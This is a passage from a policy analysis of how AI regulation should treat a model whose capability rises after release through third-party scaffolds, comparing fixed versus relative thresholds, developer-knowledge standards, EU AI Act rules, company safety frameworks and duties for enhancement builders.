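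A bar set relative to the leading model could move quickly. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its capability index had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If the leading score on M's index rose at the same pace, it would gain about 8 points in the seven months between the scaffold's release and M's first duties. A bar 10 points below the leader would rise from 62 to 70, and M, still at 65, would be out of the class before its duties began. Safeguards against hasty decisions take time, and under a relative bar that delay may make the decision pointless.

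A fixed bar has the opposite fault. As scaffolds improve, smaller and older models will reach 60, and the heavier class could eventually include models that students train. The regulator can raise the bar, but it should do so only for a reason related to danger. For example, companies may have repaired the software flaws that a model scoring 60 could exploit. N's improvement is not such a reason, because someone who could use M to attack a hospital last year can still do it after N reaches 90.

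A fixed bar fits this view better than a relative one. The view holds that equally dangerous models should be treated equally, but a relative bar can free a model from regulation even though its danger hasn't changed.

### A second trigger for particular dangers

General capability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, points out that a model can be well behind the frontier and still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. Vanschoren therefore recommends a dual trigger that combines a general capability score with results from safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour in areas such as cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. These benchmarks could detect a version of M fine-tuned to help with chemical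 weapons, even if its capability score hadn't changed.

To limit costs, Vanschoren would start with a cheap screen for general capability and signs of manipulation and loss of control. Models that reach a capability threshold, or that developers intend for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo detailed safety tests, while the others would generally be exempt. This brings back some of the problem that the dual trigger was meant to solve. The fine-tuned M could fall below the capability threshold, show no sign of manipulation or loss of control, and never be tested on chemical weapons. Adding a short weapons test to the initial screen would fix this.

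The safety benchmarks are another weakness. Vanschoren describes them as immature and incomplete, and says that tests of manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The benchmarks are good enough to decide which models need a closer look, but a regulator would struggle to defend a decision about a company's legal status based on one benchmark alone.

### Keeping status from flickering

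Because test scores are uncertain, a model near the threshold might enter the regulatory class, leave it and return within a year. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 144.6, with a 90% range from 142.6 to 147.3. A threshold of 145 would fall inside that range, so the best estimate alone wouldn't establish whether the model was above or below it.

Requiring repeated confirmation makes it much less likely that a model is wrongly put in the class. Suppose a model's true score is 58, the bar is 60, and test scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 2. One test will wrongly put the model in the class about 16% of the time. If the regulator requires two independent passes, the chance falls to about 2.5%. A model whose true score is 63 still passes both tests 87% of the time. To be independent, the two tests must use different questions, since reusing the same ones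 can repeat the same error. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a method that estimates uncertainty and compares models directly. The regulator could also use this method and require a high probability that M is above the bar.

Separate scores for entry and exit would keep a model's status steady after it enters. A model might enter at 60 and leave only after scoring below 55 in two consecutive rounds. Under the same assumptions, a model with a true score of 58 that had already entered would have less than a 1% chance of leaving in any two rounds. The drawback is that two models that both score 58 can have different duties because one of them once scored higher. Some of this is acceptable in laws meant to be predictable, but a wide gap between the entry and exit scores would be hard to defend.

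Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, which is a difficulty for any such margin. The gap between 55 and 60 may represent a small improvement on one index and a large one on another. This isn't a problem for a single fixed bar, which only requires ranking models by capability. The objection is more serious for a rule about coming within 10 points of the leader. The margin between entry and exit is still defensible if the regulator bases it on measurement error and makes no claim about how much capability five points represent.

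Leaving the class would also work differently for hosted and open-weight models. If the developer of N, the hosted model, blocks a scaffold or limits the tools N can use, N's best available score may fall, and the possibility of leaving the class gives the developer a reason to impose such limits. For M, the open-weight model, nobody can withdraw a popular scaffold from everyone who has copied it along with the weights. Under a fixed bar, M would probably stay in the class until the regulator raised it.

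### Strangers, rivals and models that nobody can recall

The complaint that a stranger should not be able to give M's developer new duties treats those duties as a penalty. Supporters can answer that classification identifies a model that needs attention without implying blame, and that the developer often knows more about the model than anyone else. This answer is convincing only if the duties are not retroactive. A law could reasonably require the developer to assess the new risk within three months and to report serious incidents from then on, but it shouldn't punish the developer for failing to do either before the scaffold existed. A grace period gives the developer some notice, though much less than a compute threshold does, and people can misuse M in the meantime. For an urgent danger, the EU's power to designate a single model might be quicker than waiting for the next round of tests.

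A competitor could exploit the rule by writing a scaffold that pushes M just over the threshold. If the scaffold works, the regulator has still learned something true about what M can now do, whatever the competitor's motive. The regulator mainly has to guard against a scaffold that raises the score without making M more useful, for instance by storing answers to the benchmark. Hidden test questions, which Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for other reasons, would expose this. If the regulator also ran every listed scaffold on every model near the threshold, the competitor would risk pushing its own model into the regulated class. That risk would do less to deter a large company whose models are already in the class.

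Developers would have reasons to manipulate the results too. M's developer might limit outside tools or discourage people from publishing good scaffolds. Limits that reduce what users can do with M are a benefit if safety is the aim, but discouraging publication may only hide what M can do.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. M's developer can't recall it or add a safeguard that users can't remove. The developer can still study the new risk, warn the public, report incidents it hears about and stop offering new downloads. It can also consider the result when deciding whether to release the weights of its next model. A law for late entrants should list duties like these and leave out the impossible ones. Even then, most of the danger from M would remain, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model with the scaffold would still have both.

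## The view that status should turn on what the developer knew or should have tracked

On this view, an outside builder's tool should count toward M's regulatory status once M's developer knows, or ought to know, what the tool does for M. The developer has nothing to act on before that point, but can't plead ignorance afterwards. This is a middle position for people who think it unfair that a stranger's scaffold creates duties for the developer, but also think it reckless to ignore a model that now scores 65.

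A rule based on the developer's knowledge still needs a measure of the model, because there has to be some fact for the developer to know. If status depends on training compute alone, M stays outside the class however much its developer knows about the scaffold. The middle position therefore adds a condition about the developer's knowledge to the capability threshold of 60. Its supporters also have to choose which fact the developer must know. A developer may know that a scaffold exists without knowing that it helps M, or know that it helps without knowing that it raises M's score above 60, which someone has to run tests to find out.

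### Three standards on one timeline

Suppose the company releases M in January. The outside builder publishes the scaffold in July, a public leaderboard lists M at 65 in September, and a regulator writes to the company about the result in November.

Actual knowledge is the simplest standard. Under this standard, M enters the class when the people responsible for it at the company learn that it scores above 60. That could happen in July if an engineer there tries the scaffold, or in September if someone there reads the leaderboard. It happens in November at the latest. To prove an earlier date, the regulator would need internal emails or a witness.

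Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing because the party should have found it out. Courts often reason this way about a shopkeeper who never noticed a spill that had been on the floor for hours. M's status depends on how thorough a search the law requires. Few people would expect a company to find and test every scaffold in the week it appears. Missing a result on a well-known leaderboard is much harder to excuse, so M would enter the class in September or soon after, once the company had time to check the result.

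Under a third standard, M's status depends on what a careful developer would have foreseen in January. Somebody was obviously going to build a scaffold for M, so the dispute is over how large a gain the developer should have expected. If scaffolds had typically added 10 to 15 points to comparable models, a careful developer would have expected M to reach 55 at most, and M stays outside the class even after it scores 65. If they had typically added 20 to 30 points, M belongs in the class from January, six months before the scaffold existed.

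| Event | Actual knowledge | Constructive knowledge | Foreseeable at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: release | Outside | Outside | Inside if a gain of 20 points was foreseeable, otherwise outside |
| July: scaffold published | Outside, unless the developer tests M with it | Outside, unless a reasonable search would already have revealed the gain | No change |
| September: leaderboard lists 65 | Inside only if the developer sees the result | Inside after a reasonable time to notice and check | No change |
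| November: regulator's letter | Inside | Already inside | No change |

A foreseeability standard gives the developer the most notice, but it is hard to apply fairly after the fact. Once people know that M gained 25 points, they tend to overestimate how predictable the gain was. A regulator could make developers write down before release how much they expect scaffolds to add, but a developer that wants to stay outside the class will then write down a low number. If a scaffold's effect surprises everyone, M's status does not change under this standard, however dangerous M becomes.

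The letter removes any argument about dates, but it moves the work of searching from the developer to the regulator, who may not be able to do it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a set of commitments for developers of models in the EU's heavier class, came out in July 2025 with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They worried that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, lacked the capacity to scan the frontier of AI development, and wrote that nobody there had that job. An office without that capacity might send its November letter a year late.

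### What the EU makes a developer watch

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". Knowing in advance brings the deadline forward, so a developer that learns in March that its training run will pass the threshold in June must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. Failing to notice doesn't extend the deadline, which is still two weeks from the day the model passes the threshold.

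The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that a model enters the heavier class as soon as it meets the condition, even if its provider doesn't know that it has. The provider must comply from then on. The exception is a model that the Commission designates on its own judgment, for which the duties start when the Commission informs the provider.

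For compute, the Commission reads "becomes known" as a foreseeability standard. A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model will pass 10^25 operations. A provider can estimate compute in advance, but M's developer had no comparable way to know about the scaffold.

Under the guidelines, M's developer also has a duty to closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's life, even though M, at 8×10^24 operations, is below the threshold. Since the Commission counts only later development by the provider or on its behalf, the developer can do this from its own records. It has to notice if its planned fine-tuning will add another 2×10^24 operations, but it doesn't have to find out what unrelated third parties are doing with M.

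The guidelines don't require M's developer to monitor capability for the purpose of notice. Unless the Commission adopts a delegated act (secondary legislation) that adds benchmarks or other indicators, only compute figures can trigger the duty to notify, so the developer can ignore every leaderboard and still comply fully. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and someone could argue that the Act itself includes in the class any model that matches the most advanced ones, whatever its compute. That argument wouldn't apply to M, which scores 65 against the leading model's 72 with the same scaffold.

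Providers of general-purpose models have a similar duty to keep their technical documentation up to date throughout a model's life, partly so that companies building on the model understand its capabilities. But this takes much less work than searching for outsiders' results. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are also exempt under certain conditions, unless the model is in the more heavily regulated class.

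The other duty applies to a model above 10^25 operations whose provider has persuaded the European Commission that the model doesn't belong in the class. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Those facts can include benchmark results and expected tool use, so an outsider's scaffold that invalidated them would arguably require a new notice. A developer with such an exemption would be wise to keep checking what its model can do.

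If the Commission added a benchmark threshold, the current notice rule would be stricter than any of the three knowledge standards. Suppose the threshold were 60 and the regulator accepted results with any public scaffold. M would meet the threshold the day the scaffold came out in July, and the notice would be due two weeks later, well before the leaderboard listed the result. The middle position would require changing the rule so that the two weeks started when the provider knew or should have known that M met the threshold.

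American law gives developers little more guidance on when to reassess a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines which changes to a system require updated disclosures between scheduled reports. The paper covers systems that companies use internally, where changes can be frequent and invisible to outsiders. The same gap leaves developers to decide for themselves whether to report a new third-party scaffold before the next scheduled report.

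### When the model is already in the class

The position would be very different if the company had trained M with 3×10^25 operations. It could then sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and follow the Code's safety and security chapter. The Act's duties themselves are enforceable. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

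The Code combines all three knowledge standards. A signatory's risk assessment should cover, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software that people may build around the model and the computing power they will have when they run it. Elicitation has to match both the efforts of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. To judge expected use, the developer considers the integrations it plans and those already in use for similar models, if it knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. If a coding scaffold was popular with a rival's model in December, M's developer should have tested M with it before the January release.

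The developer then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for later capability improvements and for tests that understated what the model can do. Suppose it sets its own danger level at 60. M's score of 40 looks safe if scaffolds usually add 10 points, but leaves no margin if they usually add 20. The developer's report to the AI Office must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. It might write that the argument fails if any public scaffold takes M above 55, and it would then be committed to reopening the assessment if someone later built such a scaffold.

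The European Commission's chapter requires post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about the model's capabilities and effects after release. The suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, forums and social media for patterns of use. A signatory must consider these methods but doesn't have to use them all. It must also give suitable outside evaluators, who have no reason to underestimate the model, free access to its most capable version, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

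The developer must revise its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its argument for acceptable risk no longer holds, and monitoring can supply those grounds. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing at the time of use, and a material change in how others integrate the model into AI systems. A scaffold that takes M from 40 to 65 fits all three. If the developer deliberately makes a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before the change goes on the market. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time to finish after it becomes aware of the grounds.

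The trigger for an update is therefore objective, but the deadline runs from when the developer actually becomes aware of it. If M's developer sees the leaderboard in September, it has to start a full reassessment then and send the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it. If it overlooks the leaderboard until November, the time for the update runs from November, but the regulator can still ask why its monitoring missed a public result for two months. Deadlines for serious incidents also run from awareness, and range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

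A separate rule covers some of what monitoring misses. A signatory must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or another exception applies. The scaffold could also affect models other than M, because the Code lets a developer skip some work on a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". If M were the reference and the scaffold cast doubt on M's safety, the developer would have six months to find another reference for the models compared with M, or to assess them in full.

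The weak point is the word "material", because providers themselves determine which changes are material to their safety argument, as Kwon and Casper point out. Martino Lena has a similar complaint about the Code as a whole, which names the steps at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant. A developer could see M's score of 65, decide that the leaderboard's tasks have little to do with its risk scenarios, and leave the report unchanged. That decision might be correct, but the AI Office would have to run its own tests to find out.

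### What companies say will make them look again

The leading companies have also published policies, which are more specific about the companies' own changes to a model than about changes made by others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months on all of its publicly deployed models. It also requires extra analysis between reports when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. A third party's scaffold for a model already on sale meets neither condition.

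The scheduled report should still cover it, though possibly late. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A scaffold that came out the day after that date could go unreported for about seven months, one until the current report appears and up to six more until the next.

The slow schedule has some justification. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page about past versions of the policy that it extended an earlier testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, low-quality elicitation. It also admits that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. A company that tests often but badly may learn less about what outsiders can achieve than one that tests twice a year with good scaffolds.

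Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It checks later versions for material capability gains after each round of post-training, and repeats the full assessment if the gains could undermine its safety argument. In the first assessment, Google tries to use the scaffolds and computing power that people are likely to combine with the model. It accepts that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does, and says this calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google. After release, it "may" update its risk assessments and safety cases based on what it learns from monitoring.

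Similarly, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" after deployment and draws on sources that include outside research and post-release monitoring. OpenAI (2026) says it published this document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California law and the EU Code, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards. A scaffold like M's could prompt a review under either company's policy, but the word "may" leaves that decision to the company.

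*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored earlier policies from 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure written promises rather than conduct. But a constructive knowledge standard needs a written benchmark for what a diligent developer does, and these policies are too vague to provide one.

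SB 53 may even discourage clearer promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to test every scaffold with more than 10,000 users than to show that it failed to monitor "as appropriate". If lawmakers want developers to search, they should write the minimum search into the law, where companies can't weaken it with vague drafting.

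### The reward for not looking

The main objection to the middle position is that it rewards ignorance. Under an actual knowledge standard, M's developer could tell its staff not to try new scaffolds or read leaderboards, and so stay outside the class until the letter came in November. A more careful company that tested the scaffold in July would have four extra months of duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that capability rules discourage testing applies even more strongly here, because the developer's status would depend directly on whether it had looked.

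The regulator may not be able to correct this from outside. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with systems that companies use internally, in which regulators need information to oversee the systems but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Public scaffolds are an easier case because the AI Office can read the same leaderboard as the developer. The same problem arises again when a customer builds a private scaffold for a hosted model and only the model's developer has any chance of noticing.

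Supporters reply that a duty to search removes the reward for not looking. If the law treats the developer as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have found, it gains nothing after September by not looking in July. This is a good reply, but it depends on enforcement. Suppose the heavier duties would cost M's developer $2 million a year. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught after a year of not looking, the fine must exceed $20 million for looking to be cheaper. If the evidence is on a famous leaderboard and the chance is 80%, a fine above $2.5 million is enough. The duty to search therefore works well for public results but badly for hidden ones. How much a developer can see is a separate factual question.

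The reply has another difficulty, which is more serious for M. In the EU, the duty to monitor capability falls on developers already in the class. M's developer is outside it and has no such duty, so there is little basis for saying that it should have known. The law would have to require developers below the threshold to monitor capability before anyone knew whether their models belonged above it. A low compute filter, such as the 10^24 operations suggested earlier, could select these developers, though most would never have any heavier duty.

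The search would have to include some testing, or developers could collect links to scaffolds without ever learning how their models score with them. A workable rule might require a developer to check a short official list of leaderboards and code repositories every three months, run its model with the most popular compatible scaffolds, and keep the results. A developer that did this honestly and found nothing would be safe from penalties even if a dangerous scaffold turned up later. The regulator could also publish large gains in an official register and treat every developer as informed two weeks after an entry appeared. M's developer would have trouble claiming it had missed the result, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what anybody had read.

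### Small developers and the end of the duty

A limited search looks affordable for the twelve-person startup. Running six benchmarks with five scaffolds would cost up to $30,000 by the earlier estimate, so testing M every three months would cost at most $120,000 a year. That is about 2% of the $5.6 million spent on computing for M's training run. But the testing cost would recur every year, and a startup with ten models above the filter could pay ten times as much.

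A full risk assessment is harder for a small developer. Under the European Commission's chapter, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations of systemic risk, and the evaluators need both technical skill and knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Few startups employ people with both. The Code lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, but it is written for models already in the class, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. A search duty for smaller developers should therefore require only a simple screen. If M's score stays below 60, the startup files the result and does nothing further. If it reaches 65, the startup tells the regulator, which can help with the full assessment.

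The law could also require less searching from a small company than from a large one. That is fair to the startup but does not reduce the danger from M. An official register would reduce this conflict, because a startup could check it as quickly as Google could.

Nobody can reasonably expect a developer to search forever. Under the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the developer stops making the model available on the market. This makes sense for a hosted model, because nobody outside can build on it once the developer shuts down the servers. But if M is open-weight, its developer can end monitoring by deleting the download page, even though thousands of copies remain in use and the scaffold keeps improving. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to withdraw M early, although the withdrawal would do almost nothing for safety.

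A fixed period after withdrawal, perhaps two years, would reduce that temptation. Alternatively, the search could end on a test like the one in the Code's security rule, which exempts a model from protection against theft once it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. M's developer could stop searching when another open-weight model did better with the same scaffolds, since most people looking for a dangerous tool would choose the stronger model. The comparison would have to cover particular dangers as well as general scores, because a fine-tuned M might remain the best available model for one kind of attack. The startup might also close before the search was due to end, leaving only the regulator to monitor what people built with the copies still on their computers.

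## The view that whoever builds the enhancement should carry the duties

Supporters of this view would put the duties on the outside builder who wrote the scaffold that took M from 40 to 65, and leave the developer's status unchanged. The builder chose to make the change, knows what it is for, and can test M with the scaffold before publishing it. The developer couldn't run that test in January because the scaffold didn't exist yet. The developer may also have gone out of business, while the builder may still be improving the scaffold.

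The argument extends the principle that a party should answer for what it does. If lawmakers use that principle only to protect M's developer, nobody is responsible for the jump to 65, so the argument applies it to the builder as well. A company that has to pay for safety tests before selling a hacking agent may limit the agent or drop the project, but its plans wouldn't change if M's developer had to pay instead. A company that builds security tools also probably employs people who can judge how dangerous they are, while the twelve-person startup that trained M may not.

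### Three places to put the duty

Williams and colleagues, who write mainly about the EU and the UK, examine what would happen if lawmakers regulated the third party that builds the enhancement, regulated the model's original developer, or relied on existing law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating builders would let an authority act directly against a dangerous scaffold or fine-tuned model. It could require the builder to test the modified model, restore safeguards that fine-tuning had removed, and report serious incidents. Even if builders only had to register, the authority would know who is building what. But the regime would be much larger, and many of the regulated firms would be small. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules, and there may not be enough qualified people to write or check so many safety assessments.

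Regulating the developer keeps the regime small. The developer of a hosted model could vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, and cap how much fine-tuning it allows, for example at 10% of the computing used in the original training. Several large developers already do some of this. But the authority has no direct power over a builder who gets around the controls, and a developer could evade a ban on certain training data by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. A cautious developer might also forbid harmless modifications to protect itself. Most of these controls are impractical for an open-weight model.

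Existing law can assign liability without a list of forbidden modifications. If M and its scaffold shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could sue whoever had been careless. But it would have to prove the carelessness and show that it caused the shutdown, and the developer and the builder hold most of the evidence. Courts also develop this kind of law slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, along with rules that make original developers plan for modifications. They would add duties for a small group of builders later if harm from modified models continued despite those measures. They acknowledge that verified cases of such harm are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to show that a modification caused it. This scarcity is a good reason to go slowly with ordinary harms, but a weaker one when the worry is a single catastrophic attack, since lawmakers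 would be waiting for the event they want to prevent.

The later rules they sketch depend first on whether the law already regulates the original model. If it does, the rules would cover a builder who knowingly makes a significant change to the model's safeguards, or when there are other reasons to believe that the modification created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large gain on tasks that matter in dangerous fields, or heavy use of computing power. A covered builder would register and then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that new safeguards have dealt with it.

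M's developer used 8×10^24 operations, so in the EU the scaffold's author would be exempt at the first step of this test. The test would work well if the developer had used 3×10^25. M would then be a regulated model, the gain of 25 points would be a reason to suspect danger if it occurred in a field such as cybersecurity, and the scaffold's author would have to investigate. Williams and colleagues intend the exemption, because they want duties on builders to reinforce the existing regime without extending it to new models. They concede that a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks after enough improvement, but their sketch offers no way to handle that case.

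### Aircraft parts and altered medicines

Other industries have dealt with altered products for decades. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to sell winglets, the upturned wingtips that save fuel, must get a supplemental type certificate. It must test and document how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, because a part that is safe on its own can make a plane unstable. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may require a new type certificate.

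This is close to what supporters want for M. The scaffold's author would test the combination of M and the scaffold, and M's developer would keep its old status. But the comparison is weak in two ways. The maker of the winglets starts from an aircraft that an authority has already certified, whereas no authority has assessed M. The maker also knows which aircraft the winglets are for, but many scaffolds work with any model, so an author might have to test twenty combinations, and one more when the next model came out.

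A company that sells a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a builder could similarly show that a modified model meets the original's safety benchmarks. This would suit a fine-tune that should only teach M legal vocabulary, but not a scaffold, which is meant to make M perform differently.

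European and British rules on changes to approved drugs are a better analogy. A licence holder only has to notify the authority of small manufacturing changes, but needs approval before any major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. An AI law could divide scaffolds in the same way, but it would be hard to decide which ones are minor. A chemist can often predict that a new tablet coating won't matter, but a scaffold's author may not know whether it adds two points or twenty-five to M's score until somebody runs M with it.

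### Gains that the developer can't test for

Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why the developer's own tests may not be enough. They call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains", and divide them into three kinds. Inference gains come from using more computation on each answer. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and specialised fine-tuning. Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have.

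Gains from extra computing at inference narrow the gap between large and small models. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. A rule that applies only to the largest models depends on those models being more capable, and extra computing can erase part of that lead.

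Improving a model through its scaffold, the tools and software built around it, often costs little compared with training a larger model. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw, and outside groups have built similar systems. As base models improve, complex scaffolds can do more with them, so the developer has more possibilities to anticipate each year.

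The case for placing duties on the builder is strongest when the enhancement relies on an asset that the model's developer can't access. Suppose a government laboratory connects a model to unpublished data on dangerous pathogens. The developer can't test that combination because it isn't allowed to see the data, so only the laboratory can find out what the model does with them. But the holders of such assets are often governments, which may be the least willing to let a civilian regulator inspect their work.

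Goemans and colleagues think system providers, the companies that build products on models, should share responsibility for frontier safety when their products are significantly more capable than the base model, as a coding assistant or general-purpose agent might be. These providers would run evaluations and add safeguards much as model developers do now, especially if the product is meant for coding, AI research or cybersecurity. The proposal doesn't extend this work to every company that uses a model, because most products built on models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, don't advance what AI can do. Model developers would still assess their models with standard scaffolds, and would help system providers by publishing detailed information about the tests.

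Google DeepMind has an interest in the proposal because it would benefit from sharing this work. Still, the proposal doesn't release developers from any duties. Goemans and colleagues also report an objection that favours regulating developers. Many of the best-known scaffold demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and if a scaffold is dangerous only with a very strong model, a regulator can concentrate on those models. They answer that as weaker models improve, more people become able to do dangerous things, even if the most dangerous things still require the best models.

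### Compute, behaviour or consequences

A law that puts duties on builders has to identify which changes matter. The Commission's indicator for outside modifiers, additional training compute above a third of the original model's, is easy to apply to fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure what the fine-tuning did. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, proposes looking at changes in behaviour. A regulator could measure these directly or estimate them from facts about how the builder changed the model.

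For direct measurement, they prefer to compare capability profiles. The regulator scores the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences. Suppose M scores 4, 5, 3 and 4, and a fine-tuned version scores 5, 5, 4 and 5. The total difference is 3. If the law requires a difference above 4 for a new model, this version still counts as M. A second builder then fine-tunes that version further, and it scores 6, 5, 5 and 5. This differs from the previous version by only 2 but from M by 5, so it counts as a new model. A regulator that compared each version only with the one before it would have missed this. The method doesn't settle who should carry the duties, and it would be odd to give them all to the second builder, who made the smaller change.

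The same measure counts a loss the same as a gain. If a builder compressed M to run on a phone and its scores fell by 5 points in total, the phone version would count as new, although it would probably be less dangerous. Profiles also miss narrow changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the profile in future work.

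Another direct method compares the two models' answers question by question, using a statistic called CAPA that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose M and a fine-tuned version each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would pick the same option about 52% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52. If M and the fine-tune agree on 88% of the questions, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.75. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, which detects smaller shifts. This method is better at finding a change in one field, such as chemistry, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used.

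Estimating the change from the amount of fine-tuning compute or data, as the one-third rule does, is usually faster and cheaper. The estimate's reliability depends on the evidence linking those amounts to behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call for experiments to establish the link. They don't propose a threshold for any of their measures, because they regard setting one as a policy decision.

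None of this helps with M's scaffold. Pacchiardi and colleagues list prompting, scaffolding and tool use among the techniques that can improve a model's performance without directly modifying it. They leave open how far a regulator should consider parts of the surrounding system. A regulator that tests only the weights will find the same profile for M before and after the scaffold appears.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes a test that could cover scaffolds. The test would keep the one-third rule, because companies can understand it, and add "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. The review is adapted from methods engineers use to find ways a product might fail. If it finds major new risks, the builder would become a provider, even without using any training compute. Hacker and Holweg argue that compute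 alone is a poor guide because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly.

One of their examples is a system that looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Its builder would gain no new regulatory status by connecting it to an ordinary company archive, but probably would by connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. They set a high bar for changes like this, which don't alter the model's weights, and would leave most harm from them to ordinary negligence law. For instance, if a maintenance assistant injures a worker because it relied on an outdated manual, the company that chose the manual should pay, and rules for AI models would add little.

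| Change to M | One-third compute rule | Capability profiles | Compute plus consequence scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold raises M from 40 to 65 | Not covered | Not covered if the test uses only the weights | Covered if the review finds major new risks |
| Short fine-tune improves M at most tasks | Not covered | Covered if the total change is large enough | Covered if the review finds major new risks |
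| Short fine-tune removes refusals about chemical weapons | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Very long fine-tune changes little | Covered | Not covered | Covered unless the builder has extensive evidence that little changed |

Consequence scanning comes closest to what this view requires, but it relies on builders to judge their own work. A builder who wanted to avoid the duties could conclude that the scaffold was harmless, and a careless one might never do the review. It is also a proposed reading of the AI Act, which Hacker and Holweg base partly on an analogy with the rules for high-risk systems. They acknowledge that only the EU's top court can settle the matter.

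Hacker and Holweg think anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so could have to compensate people who are harmed. Under the directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. To divide liability, Hacker and Holweg would run the original model under the same conditions. If it doesn't produce the harmful output, the builder of the enhancement is liable. If the model and the enhancement both contributed, the original provider and the builder may both be liable. The directive covers injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, so a hospital whose network went down would have to rely mainly on national negligence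 law for its own losses.

### When a new use makes a new provider

The EU already moves duties from one company to another in its rules for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, and the listed uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Training compute and capability scores play no part in the classification.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's current text of *Article 25*, which includes amendments from July 2026, an outside company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, substantially modifies such a system, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The company that first supplied the system then stops being the provider of that version.

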